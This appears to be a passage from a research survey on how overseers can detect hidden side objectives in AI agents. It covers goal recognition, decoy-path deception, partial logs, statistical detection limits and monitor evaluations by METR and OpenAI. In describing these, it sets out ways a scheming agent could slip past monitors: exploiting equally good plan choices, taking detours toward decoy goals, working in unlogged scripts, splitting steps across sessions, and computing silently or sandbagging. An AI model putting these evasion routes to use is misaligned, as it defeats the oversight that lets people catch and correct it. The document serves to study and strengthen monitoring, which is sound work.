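Many tasks leave the agent a choice. Suppose the office agent has to recommend one of four equally good suppliers and secretly wants a particular one to win. An honest agent that picks at random would choose that supplier a quarter of the time, while an agent with the side objective always would. One such recommendation gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which is weak evidence. Five in a row give a ratio of 4⁵ = 1,024, which raises a one-in-1,000 suspicion to roughly even odds.

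Ramírez and Geffner's cost method would miss this evidence in most tasks. If the agent could have done some of its steps in a different order, both hypotheses have a plan that differs from the observed one but has the same cost. D is then 0 for both, and the ratio stays at 1 however often the agent recommends the same supplier.

Recognisers that are better by the usual standards could also miss the side objective. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a measure, called resilience, of how sensitive a recogniser is to different action sequences for the same goal. Normally a recogniser should give the same answer whichever of several equally good plans the agent follows, but here the agent's choice between those plans is the only evidence of the side objective.

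An overseer could collect that evidence over many runs, but would need to know how honest agents choose, because they don't choose at random. A language model might favour the first supplier on a list for reasons unrelated to any goal, and if it always did so, the ratio would fall back to 1. Earlier runs of the same model would be a poor baseline if it had the side objective in those runs too.

### Objectives that nobody listed

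A recogniser's probabilities normally add up to 1 even if the agent's true goal is missing from the hypothesis set, so the wrong goals share all the probability. Anschel and Keren measured this effect using a simulated agent that moves around an obstacle towards one of two goals. They removed the agent's actual goal from the hypothesis set, leaving the other goal and two places that weren't on the way to either. They recorded how much probability each recogniser assigned to its top candidate at the end of 200 runs.

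| Recogniser | Average probability of the top candidate | Runs in which it reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| OWR (a set of Kalman filters) | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simple baseline | 0.98 | 95% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |

Every top candidate in this test was wrong. OWR assigned full confidence to a wrong goal in every run. WoRD, which learns from recorded paths how agents move towards each goal, rarely did so, but its average confidence of 0.80 was still much too high.

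Adding more goals to the list can also reduce accuracy. In a separate test with both real goals on the list, adding six irrelevant candidates lowered WoRD's accuracy from 93% to 75%. Its confidence also fell, from 0.91 to 0.60, so a user would have had some indication that its answers had become less reliable.

This limit is less fundamental than the case where the side objective needs no extra steps, because comparing the agent's steps with the assigned task can still reveal steps the task doesn't explain. An unlisted objective is hard to notice only when its steps look like the unnecessary steps that honest agents take.

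### Agents of unknown competence

An observer can't decide whether unexplained steps are waste without knowing how efficient the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's goals and how well it pursues them.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent by a reward function R, which represents the agent's goals, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The paper proves that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that produces π regardless of the reward.

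The office trace, for example, fits a competent agent that wants both the report and the payroll copy. It also fits an agent that wants only the report but reliably copies the payroll file by mistake, and even one that wants the file kept private but is extremely bad at keeping it private.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't single out the competent agent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner p and the reward R. Any explanation (p, R) has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the reverse and does the reverse of what would achieve it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is identical. The second program is at most slightly longer than the first, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite. An agent that wants nothing and just follows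 the policy π is also among the simplest explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than these odd ones. This argument relies on how intricate human biases are, since they are mainly interested in inferring human preferences, so it may be less convincing for a software agent that copies a file. The theorem itself doesn't depend on whether the agent is human.

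More observation doesn't solve the problem either, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. Comparing different assignments, as in the payroll example, helps only if the observer can assume something about how the agent's goals lead to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

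An overseer can reasonably assume that an agent is about as competent at its side objective as at its assigned task. If it compiled the sales report without a wasted step, it probably didn't read the payroll file and copy it to a shared folder by accident. The trace can't prove this assumption, though, and it is less useful for an agent that also compiles the report badly.

A nearly correct model of how an agent's behaviour depends on reward can still lead to a badly wrong conclusion about what the agent wants. Skalse and Abate analysed the three most common models, perfect optimality and two kinds of noisy rationality, and found that all three can be highly sensitive to some errors, such as being wrong about the effects of the agent's actions or how much it values the future. Their results are theoretical, and they cite an experiment in which the inference errors shrank as the model improved.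 The result of the calculation for the office trace also depended heavily on the efficiency constant b.

### Agents that take the observer into account

Masters and Vered's *What's the Context?* examines standard modelling choices, including whether the agent knows about the observer. A recogniser that assumes the agent is indifferent to being observed compares how natural the observed actions would be for each goal. An agent that understands this can choose actions that would be natural for a goal other than its own. The recogniser may then identify the wrong goal even if its calculation is correct under its assumptions.

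An agent with a single goal needs extra steps for such a disguise, so the number it is allowed limits how long the disguise can last. In what Keren and colleagues call bounded deception, the agent uses a budget of extra steps to follow an optimal path to another goal. In the airport, a passenger for the international gate with two steps to spare could take five of the six steps towards the domestic gate, then turn round and reach the international gate on the last permitted step.

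#### A defence and its results

A recent defence looks for these extra steps. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, built PAC-OGR, a framework that goes around an existing recogniser and adjusts its scores. For each candidate goal, it does the following after every action:

1. It adds the number of actions so far to an estimate of how many the agent still needs. If the agent heads straight for the goal, this total stays constant, because each action reduces the remaining distance by one. A wasted action raises the total by 1, and a step in the wrong direction raises it by 2.
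2. It fits a straight line to the recent totals and takes the slope a, treating negative slopes as 0.
3. It multiplies the recogniser's score for the goal by 1 − arctan(a)/(π/2). A slope of 0 leaves the score unchanged, a slope of 1 halves it, and a slope of 2 reduces it to about 30%.

Serina and colleagues tested the framework on ORL, which tracks landmarks, and CLERNet, a neural network that processes the actions in order. They used 350 problems in each of four planning domains: stacking blocks, running depots, directing drivers and delivering packages. Some agents first headed for a state close to several goals, and others first achieved a decoy goal similar to the true one. The table shows the percentage of observed steps after which the true goal had the highest score, averaged over the domains.

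| Agent's behaviour | ORL | ORL with PAC-OGR | CLERNet | CLERNet with PAC-OGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 43.6 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Stays close to several goals | 28.8 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Achieves a decoy goal first | 11.1 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.6 |

The PAC-OGR defence recovered far less performance than deception removed. It recovered about a third of ORL's loss when the agent stayed close to several goals, but only 15% when the agent used a decoy, and even less for CLERNet. In the package-delivery domain, the defence mostly made the results slightly worse. It also made CLERNet converge on the right goal slightly later, on average, when the agent stayed close to several goals.

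PAC-OGR also has a filter for logs that an intruder has altered. If a log contains an impossible sequence, the filter removes actions whose preconditions mostly don't hold and whose effects mostly don't matter to later steps. Altered logs were a smaller problem than deceptive agents. Even when the intruder replaced some actions with false ones, ORL's score fell only from 43.6 to 36.5, and the filter raised it to 36.7. The filter slightly reduced scores when the intruder deleted actions, because it can't restore missing steps and sometimes removes genuine ones.

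#### Why a side objective is a harder case

Serina and colleagues studied agents with one true goal, for which progress towards anything else is a detour. An agent with a side objective also aims to complete its assigned task. It can spend ten steps on the sales report without wasting any, so hiding the side objective takes almost no extra work.

The slope test could lower suspicion of the side objective. In the office trace, the total for the payroll copy alone starts at 5. While the agent works on the report, the remaining distance to the copy stays the same and the total climbs to 11 by step 10. With exact distances, the fitted slope is about 0.7, and the framework would multiply the payroll copy's score by 0.61 just before the agent makes the copy.

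The total for the report and the copy together stays at 12, so the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing both would receive no penalty. PAC-OGR might therefore still be useful against side objectives if its hypotheses included combined goals, but Serina and colleagues did not test this. The calculation also shows that scoring a side objective separately from the assigned task is risky, because honest work on the task then looks like a loss of interest in the side objective.

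### Objectives that remain recognisable

A side objective remains recognisable if it requires distinctive steps, meaning steps that the assigned task gives the agent no reason to take. These are most useful to an overseer when they come before the harm. If the report contains only sales figures, reading the payroll file is distinctive, and the overseer can see it at least one step before the agent copies the file. If the report also needs the total payroll cost, the agent has a legitimate reason to read the file, and the first distinctive step is copying it.

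A side objective is easier to recognise when it requires more extra steps. Even if the cost method allows for a fairly wasteful agent (b = 1), the likelihood ratio grows from about 4 for two extra steps to 75 for five and 11,000 for ten. Mixing these steps into the assigned work doesn't reduce the final ratio, because the calculation depends on the number of extra steps, not on where they occur. The exact figures hold only if honest agents waste steps in the way the formula assumes.

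An irreversible step can rule out the assigned task as an explanation, even if the overseer allows for a very inefficient agent. Suppose the overseer's description of the task requires that nobody outside the company has the payroll data. An honest agent that copies the file to the wrong internal folder can delete the copy and still complete the task, so an overseer who allows enough wasted steps can explain the copy as a mistake. If the agent emails the file to an outsider, no later action can undo the disclosure, so no plan for the task as described can include the email, however many wasted steps the overseer allows. But sending the email is also the harm, so a monitor can prevent it only by recognising an earlier step, such as attaching the file, or by checking the email before the software sends it.

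## How much is lost when only part of the work is seen?

An overseer often sees only part of an agent's work. Reading every step of every run is expensive, so a company might check only a sample. Its logging software also may not record everything the agent does. How much harder this makes it to detect a hidden side objective often depends more on which steps go unseen than on how many.

### How benchmarks create gaps

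Observability is the share of an agent's actions that the observer sees. In the standard benchmarks, a problem with 10% observability is made by taking a complete plan and keeping each action with a probability of 10%. The gaps left by the missing actions are not marked.

One missing action can make an agent's goal much less clear. In an example from *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell "red", "bed" or "sad". When all six of its actions are visible, the word is obviously "red", but it is less clear if the last action, which puts the R on the E, is missing.

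A random 10% of a plan's actions can include a late, revealing one, while someone watching a run live has seen only the early ones. Benchmark results at 10% observability are therefore a better guide to auditing finished runs than to stopping an agent partway through.

### Language models and incomplete traces

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, by Gusmão and colleagues, compares four language models with a recogniser that counts landmarks. Each model received a description of the possible actions, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. It had to score every goal and return the highest-scoring one, or several if they tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

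The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks (Blocks World), delivering packages by truck (Driverlog), moving containers with cranes and robots (Dock-Worker Robots), and a simple domain with short plans (Campus). The last three columns show how accuracy changed from 10% to full observability.

| Domain | Candidate goals | Actions in a full plan | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 |
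|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 20.3 | 14.5 | 44% → 100% | 63% → 99% | 53% → 77% |
| Campus | 2.0 | 5.4 | 87% → 100% | 93% → 87% | 93% → 100% |
| Driverlog | 7.1 | 21.7 | 45% → 100% | 65% → 100% | 44% → 96% |
| Dock-Worker Robots | 7.3 | 51.9 | 38% → 93% | 74% → 93% | 25% → 54% |

Averaged over all the problems, accuracy was as follows:

| Observability | Average actions seen | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
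|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 7.4 | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 16.8 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 21.3 | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

These averages mostly reflect Blocks World, which supplied 246 of the 429 problems at each partial level.

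Landmark counting loses more than half its accuracy when observability falls from 100% to 10%, because an observer who sees few actions also sees few landmarks. GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, appears to do much better, but at 10% it returned an average of 4.9 tied goals, compared with 1.3 for landmark counting. In Blocks World, it returned an average of 6.6 of about 20 candidate goals. Picking that many at random would include the true goal about a third of the time, so its 63% accuracy is better than guessing but not very useful to an investigator.

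Gusmão and colleagues also report precision, which gives a correct answer less credit the more goals it contains. With 10% of the plan visible, landmark counting had a precision of 39%, GPT-OSS 28% and GPT-5.4 15%. With the full plan visible, GPT-OSS had the highest precision, at 94%.

The number of tied goals probably also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy fell when it saw 30% of the actions instead of 10%. It narrowed its answers from an average of 4.6 goals to 2.0, and often dropped the true one. Its precision rose from 15% to 22%, so the extra evidence helped, but the model ruled out more goals than that evidence justified.

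Some errors occurred because missing actions can make a sequence look impossible, for example if an agent puts down a block that it never picked up. The prompt didn't mention that actions might be missing. GPT-OSS ignored such a contradiction in one problem, but in another, a contradiction led it to give every goal the same score. Qwen sometimes called the sequence impossible and named no goal. A monitor's instructions should probably state that the log is incomplete.

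Other errors were not caused by missing actions. In one problem, GPT-5.4 saw every action but still worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks. GPT-4o's written explanations often contradicted its own scores, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a model's explanation is the reason for its verdict.

Stronger models have come out since, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. The test's design is a more lasting limitation because, as in most recognition benchmarks, every trace had a single goal from the list and every observed action was part of a plan for it. At 10% observability, the recogniser received an average of 2.7 actions. The office agent's payroll copy has only two steps of its own, so a 10% sample would contain an average of 0.2 of them.

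### The chance of seeing a short side objective

Suppose a side objective takes k steps beyond the assigned task, and the overseer sees each step with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of missing one step is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Extra steps | 10% of steps seen | 30% seen | 50% seen |
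|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Sampling is thus fairly likely to include at least one step of a long side objective, but likely to miss a short one entirely. The formula also assumes that the agent can't predict which steps the overseer will check. In the game described by Lisý and colleagues, the observer similarly chooses which detector to use at each moment, and both players generally need to randomise to play optimally.

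An overseer who sees one of the steps may still not recognise the goal. For example, the sample might include step 5 of the office trace, where the agent reads the payroll file, but not step 11, where it writes the copy. In the pending-set example, an agent that had read the file was still four times as likely to be just looking as to be planning a copy. At 10% observability, the overseer has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two steps, but only a 1% chance of seeing both.

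Step 11 is also more informative than step 5, which is unfortunate because step 11 is the harmful one. If the overseer sees only step 11, a planner can infer step 5, because an agent can't copy a file it hasn't read. The shortest report plan that includes writing the copy therefore takes 12 steps, and D, the number of extra steps for the report alone, is 2, as it is with a complete log. If the overseer sees only step 5, D is 1.

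A sample is more likely to include at least one step of a 20-step side objective than of a shorter one, but a 10% sample would still contain only about two of the 20 steps. The monitor would have to notice that both are unnecessary for the assigned task and serve a common purpose, probably without seeing the steps that connect them.

A sample with nothing suspicious also proves little. Suppose the overseer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent made a payroll copy, and then sees neither payroll step. A sample of 10% of the steps would miss both payroll steps 81% of the time, so the overseer's estimate falls only to about 0.8%. With 90% of the steps visible, it would fall to about 0.01%.

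### Reconstructing missing steps

An observer can sometimes infer unseen actions from visible ones. In an example from Geib and Goldman, the observer of a computer network sees an intruder take just two actions: gaining administrator rights and changing a web page. In their plan library, the first action belongs only to data theft and the second only to vandalism, and each must follow a scan and a break-in. The two observations therefore imply two interleaved goals and at least four unseen steps.

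The effects of an action can reveal it too. If the event logs have disappeared, Geib and Goldman's recogniser infers that the intruder deleted them, even if nothing recorded the deletion. Similarly, an overseer who checks the shared folder after each run could find the payroll data there and know that something had put it there, whatever the log contains. This check wouldn't prevent the copying or reveal an agent that had read the file but not yet copied it.

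Reconstruction becomes less certain as the number of possible missing steps grows. In another of Geib and Goldman's examples, the only evidence is a break-in and deleted logs, and the recogniser allows for up to three unseen actions. Nine sequences then fit the evidence, and theft and vandalism are equally likely. Geib and Goldman limit the number of unseen actions to keep the search manageable, but they also suggest replacing the limit with probabilities. Their model can account for some actions being harder to hide than others, so that a missing record of a conspicuous action is stronger evidence that it didn't happen.

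Another way to control the search is to penalize unseen actions. *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, by Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, adds a fixed penalty to the duration of every action, which encourages the planner to explain the observations with as few unseen actions as possible. This rule makes sense for a faulty sensor, but it would make a side objective harder to find. If a sample of the office trace contains neither payroll step, explaining it by the report alone always takes fewer unseen actions than explaining it by the report and the copy together.

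### Gaps that follow a pattern

The sampling formula can be badly wrong when the gaps in a log aren't random. Suppose the log contains ten of the office trace's twelve steps, an observability of 83%. If each step had a one-in-six chance of being missed at random, the overseer would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one payroll step. But if the agent handles the payroll file inside a script whose operations aren't logged, the chance is zero, even though the average observability is the same.

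Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) study gaps of this kind in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*. They divide actions into ones the observer always sees and ones it never sees. They then extend worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) to measure the maximum number of steps, seen or unseen, that an agent can take before the visible ones reveal its goal.

Their example has a truck, three packages and three locations. The truck and packages 1 and 2 start at location 1, and package 3 is at location 2. The truck is doing one of two jobs:

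- Job A: take package 1 to location 2, and packages 2 and 3 to location 3.
- Job B: take package 1 to location 3 and package 3 to location 1.

If the observer sees everything and the driver works efficiently, the wcd is 1. Both jobs can start by loading package 1, but the next action reveals which job it is. If a roof covers the loading areas, the observer sees only the truck's movements. For both jobs, the truck drives from location 1 to location 2 and then to location 3, and only job B requires it to drive back. A driver doing job A can therefore complete all eight steps without the observer being sure of the job, which raises the wcd to 8. Even if the truck stays at location 3, the observer can't conclude that the driver is doing job A, because an idle driver looks the same as one who is unloading packages out of sight.

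Adding one sensor that detects the loading of package 2 brings the wcd back down to 1, because only job A requires that action. The sensor raises the number of visible steps in job A only from two to three out of eight, yet the observer can identify the job as quickly as with a complete record. For the office agent, the equivalent would be to record every access to the payroll file, even if the rest of the log is incomplete.

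Keren and colleagues prove that hiding actions never reduces the number of goals that fit an observation. They also prove that a single new sensor can lower the wcd only if it covers an unseen action on one of the longest ambiguous paths, so a designer can start with those actions.

Their experiments show smaller average effects than the truck example. In four domains, they made a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the possible actions permanently invisible. With 10% hidden, the average wcd rose by at most about 6%, and with 20% hidden it rose by between 7% and 37%. In a set of delivery problems based on the truck example, hiding all loading and unloading raised the average wcd from 3.77 to 4.87 (29%). Adding up to four sensors then reduced it to 3.9, almost as low as with full observability. These averages don't separate the effect of which actions are hidden from the effect of how many are hidden,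 so the truck example is clearer evidence that the pattern matters.

Records that are too coarse cause similar problems. *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, by Wayllace, Keren and colleagues, extends the model to low-resolution sensors and actions with uncertain outcomes, and proposes refining the sensors as a remedy. A coarse log has the same drawback as a monitor that groups commands too coarsely, except that nobody can recover the lost detail later.

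#### Unread reasoning and separate sessions

An agent's written reasoning can be missing from the whole trace, for example because the agent's developer doesn't share it. This generally weakens monitors, and it may remove the only evidence of a side objective that requires no extra steps.

Splitting work between sessions creates a different kind of gap, because every step is on record but no monitor reads them all together. Shvo and colleagues study a related problem with several agents. In one example, truck drivers have to wait for hoist operators to load the crates, so Shvo and colleagues argue that a recogniser can't analyse each agent separately. In another, Bob cuts vegetables for a salad, and Ann uses some of them in her pasta sauce. Someone who watched only Bob would miss his contribution to the sauce.

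Suppose the office agent reads the payroll file in Monday's session and saves some figures in its notes, then copies the notes to the shared folder in Tuesday's session. On Monday, the monitor sees an unnecessary file access, which could be a mistake. On Tuesday, it sees the agent copying its own notes. Only a monitor that connects the two sessions can detect that the first step made the second possible. If the overseer reviews a random half of all sessions, it has a one in four chance of seeing both. This example extrapolates from work on several agents to one agent over time, which Shvo and colleagues did not test.

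### Weak signals in a long trace

A monitor that reads every step can still miss a side objective if no single step looks very suspicious. Statisticians have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which a few slightly unusual measurements may be hidden among many ordinary ones. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the example of covert communications, where a few radio frequencies carry a little more power than usual and the listener doesn't know which.

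Applied to an agent, the model works like this. A monitor gives each of n steps a suspicion score. Honest steps have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small fraction ε of the steps are off-task, and their scores have the same spread but a higher mean, μ. The monitor has to decide whether the trace contains any off-task steps at all. Donoho and Jin write the two quantities as

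ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n),

so a higher β means rarer off-task steps and a higher r means that they stand out more. Reliable detection requires r to be above this boundary:

ρ\*(β) = β − 1/2, if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ\*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if 3/4 < β < 1

Above the boundary, the best test's false alarm and miss rates both approach zero as n grows. Below it, the sum of the two rates approaches 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing without looking at the data.

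If 10 of 10,000 steps are off-task, ε is 0.001 and β is 0.75, so r has to be above 0.25. That gives μ = √(2 × 0.25 × ln 10,000) ≈ 2.15. The off-task steps must therefore score about 2.15 standard deviations above honest ones on average. The same formula gives these values for other cases:

| Steps the monitor scores | Off-task steps among them | Required difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
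| 10,000 | 30 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2.81 |
| 5,000 (a random half) | 5 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 (a random tenth) | 1 | 3.72 |

The last two rows combine weak signals with sampling. Reading half of the trace raises the requirement only slightly, but reading a tenth raises it from 2.15 to about 3.7. (The final value is the limit of the formula as β approaches 1.) A random tenth also has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten off-task steps.

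#### A test that reaches the boundary

Donoho and Jin show that a test called higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary, even when the number of off-task steps and how much they stand out are unknown. It develops the statistician John Tukey's idea of comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. In Tukey's example, a young psychologist is proud to have found 11 results significant at the 5% level in 250 tests, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5.

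Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels α and keeps the largest standardised excess:

HC = max √n × (share of steps significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Using only the most suspicious step works just as well when off-task steps are very rare (β of at least 3/4), but less well when they are more common. With 30 off-task steps in 10,000, that simpler test would need a difference of 1.68 instead of 1.55.

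Detecting that a trace contains off-task steps is easier than identifying which steps they are. Suppose a trace has ten off-task steps that score 2.15 higher on average than the honest steps, and the monitor flags every step that scores above 2.15. It would flag about five of the off-task steps and roughly 160 honest ones.

#### How far the limit applies to agents

The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, so 2.15 is best treated as a rough minimum. With 10,000 steps, a difference of exactly 2.15 would not be enough for reliable detection. The highest honest score would typically be about 3.9, and there is only about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the ten off-task steps would score higher.

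The calculation also assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, that all the off-task steps stand out equally on average, and that the distribution of honest scores is known. Agent traces would probably violate all of these. An honest agent that retries a failing command ten times might produce ten high scores in a row, which a test that assumes independence would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Donoho and Jin find that higher criticism also works for a range of non-normal distributions, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) lists later work on strongly dependent data and correlated noise.

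Dependence between steps can also help the monitor. The boundary applies to unrelated scores, but the steps of a side objective support one another. A plan recogniser that gives weight to these links could in principle detect a side objective whose individual steps fall below the boundary, as long as it sees the linked steps.

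## How well do present monitors spot side tasks?

To test monitors, researchers give an agent an ordinary assignment, the main task, and privately instruct it to also do a second job, the side task. A monitor that knows the main task but not the private instruction then scores the agent's work. In other runs, the agent gets only the main task, so the researchers can count false alarms.

Because researchers plant the side task themselves, they know which runs contain it, but the agent is following an instruction. An agent with its own objective might choose its steps more carefully or reveal less in its reasoning, so these results are only a rough guide to how well monitors would catch it.

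### Stronger monitors and stronger agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of this kind in January 2026. The six main tasks would take a person between two minutes and several hours. They include looking up the number of votes cast in an Austrian election and getting a small language model to reveal a password. The nine side tasks would take between ten seconds and two hours. Some are harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a short list, but others would worry an overseer, such as installing a software package with a known severe vulnerability.

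Each monitor was a language model that read the transcript and estimated the probability that the agent had pursued anything besides its assigned task. The monitors mainly checked for anomalies, although their instructions also listed a few things to look for, such as backdoors in code. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of honest runs. METR then counted how often the agent completed the side task without setting off the alarm.

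METR ranks models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons completed more of them undetected. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the two time horizons predicted fairly well how often the agent would succeed undetected. If this pattern holds, a company that upgrades its agents but keeps its old monitor will probably miss more side tasks.

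The individual catch rates are much less certain than the trend. Only about six of the roughly 120 honest runs determine a 5% threshold, and METR's widest confidence intervals spanned around 50 percentage points. Some misses were technical failures. When a transcript was too long for a monitor to read, METR recorded a score of zero, which affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weakest monitors.

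The agents were also fairly easy to catch. METR had not trained them to hide anything, and most acted conspicuously. Some older models even mentioned the hidden task in their visible output. The choice of test runs can greatly change a monitor's results. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful runs, depending on how the researchers generated them. However, METR made little effort to optimize its monitors, and both agents and monitors have improved since.

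### Side tasks that leave one visible action

GPT-5 was among the strongest monitors in METR's test. It caught nearly every successful run of two side tasks that involved a lot of visible work: running a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a computer, and solving a puzzle that would take a person about two hours. Its failures tended to come from side tasks that the agent could do mostly in its reasoning. Counting the odd numbers in a list, for example, requires no tools, so the only visible action is writing one number in a notes file, which an honest agent might also do.

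METR questions whether anyone should expect even a very capable monitor to catch such cases. Its side tasks mixed the ability to take unauthorised actions unnoticed with the ability to compute silently, and it wants future tests to separate the two. Unauthorised actions change something in the agent's environment, so a perfect monitor could in principle always tell whether the agent had succeeded. Silent computation may leave nothing in the transcript to find. For example, an agent could decide to do badly on a test without taking a single unusual action.

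The office agent's payroll copy requires two unauthorised actions, and a complete log would contain both. METR's results on the number-counting task therefore don't imply that monitors would miss it. A side objective that needed only one ordinary-looking write would be closer to the cases GPT-5 missed.

### Monitors that notice and excuse

Apart from the weakest models, METR's monitors were generally good at describing what happened in a transcript, including actions unrelated to the main task. But they often wrongly judged those actions not suspicious enough to flag.

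In one run, the agent's main task was to get the password out of the small language model by talking to it. The agent also downloaded and ran the vulnerability tool. GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, noticed this but reasoned that the agent could be trying every possible way to learn the password. The tool examines the agent's own computer, so it was unlikely to help get a password out of another model.

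GPT-5 made a subtler mistake when monitoring an agent whose side task was to put a particular phrase in its notes file. In one run, the agent wrote the phrase, searched the file to check that it was there, and then added it again. METR thinks a person would probably have found this suspicious. But two versions of GPT-5, neither of which could see the agent's reasoning, failed to flag the run. They mentioned that the agent had taken unnecessary notes but not that it kept returning to the same phrase. One of them put the probability of a side task at 3%, below the 12% needed to flag the run.

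Telling the monitor to be stricter would not necessarily fix this. Honest agents also take unnecessary steps, so a stricter monitor would give them higher scores too, and METR would have to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 5%. The monitor has to get better at distinguishing honest agents' unnecessary steps from those that serve a side task. Its explanations for steps are a natural place to start, because GPT-4o accepted a vague connection between the scan and the password without working out how the scan could have helped.

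A third kind of error was simply overlooking the side task. In one long transcript, the agent stopped halfway through a machine-learning exercise to solve an unrelated combinatorics problem. GPT-4o put the probability of a side task at zero and reported that the agent had kept to its assigned task. METR found that such misses were more common on longer main tasks.

### What the agent's reasoning adds

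With GPT-5 as the agent, METR's monitors caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks when they saw only its actions and other visible output. When they could also read its reasoning, they caught 80%. The summary at the top of METR's post puts the improvement at over 50 percentage points, but the body puts it at about 28. Both figures describe the same comparison. METR has corrected the results twice, and the summary matches only the older versions:

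| Version of the result | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 92% | 53 points |
| Corrected in January 2026 | 30% | 88% | 58 points |
| Corrected in July 2026 | 52% | 80% | 28 points |

The summary was therefore probably left unchanged by mistake, and 28 points is the figure to use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corrected catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain the smaller gain. Claude was also easier to catch when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning.

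These rates are averages over monitors of very different strength, so 52% is not the best monitor's rate. The comparison may also be imperfect because, for runs with visible reasoning, METR used only main tasks that were already public, and only OpenAI models monitored GPT-5.

OpenAI compared the two kinds of evidence more systematically in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It gave a GPT-5 monitor one of three views of an agent's work: the actions and final answer, the reasoning alone, or everything. It scored each monitor by multiplying its true-positive rate by its true-negative rate (the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged). A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and flags 5% of honest ones would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

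Monitors that saw everything did best overall. Surprisingly, monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions, even though the reasoning contained no tool calls or final answers. This is discouraging for classical plan recognition. But the scores cover a broad set of tests, including diagnoses from patient data and multiple-choice questions with hints. Actions may be more informative for finding an extra file access, which is a very different task from detecting the influence of a hint.

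Two of the tests involved harmful side tasks. In one, the agent worked on a copy of OpenAI's own code. The other used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a collection of simulated workplaces where an agent receives both an ordinary assignment and a hidden harmful one. In both tests, monitors often raised an alarm when an agent had tried to do the side task and failed, and the labels counted these alarms as false positives. From an overseer's point of view, the alarms were correct, because a failed attempt still reveals the hidden objective. OpenAI removed some of the ambiguous runs as a temporary solution.

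Both belong to a group of tests in which an agent's actions or outputs determine whether it misbehaved. Apart from one set with broken tools, the only missed cases OpenAI found in this group seemed to be mislabelled. That is much better than METR's 80%, but the two results are compatible because OpenAI used one strong monitor and mostly substantial kinds of misbehaviour, while METR averaged over many monitors and included side tasks that took ten seconds. OpenAI did find real misses in the tests with broken tools, where an agent misbehaved by falsely reporting that it had done its job. It suggests that such a simple lie probably requires no written reasoning. Outside this group, OpenAI concludes that a test of deliberate underperformance must also contain some cases that the monitor could not have detected.

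Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar performance and better monitoring by using more compute. Asking the agent follow-up questions after it had finished, and showing its new reasoning to the monitor, also substantially improved results in many of the tests.

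#### Evidence that may be disappearing

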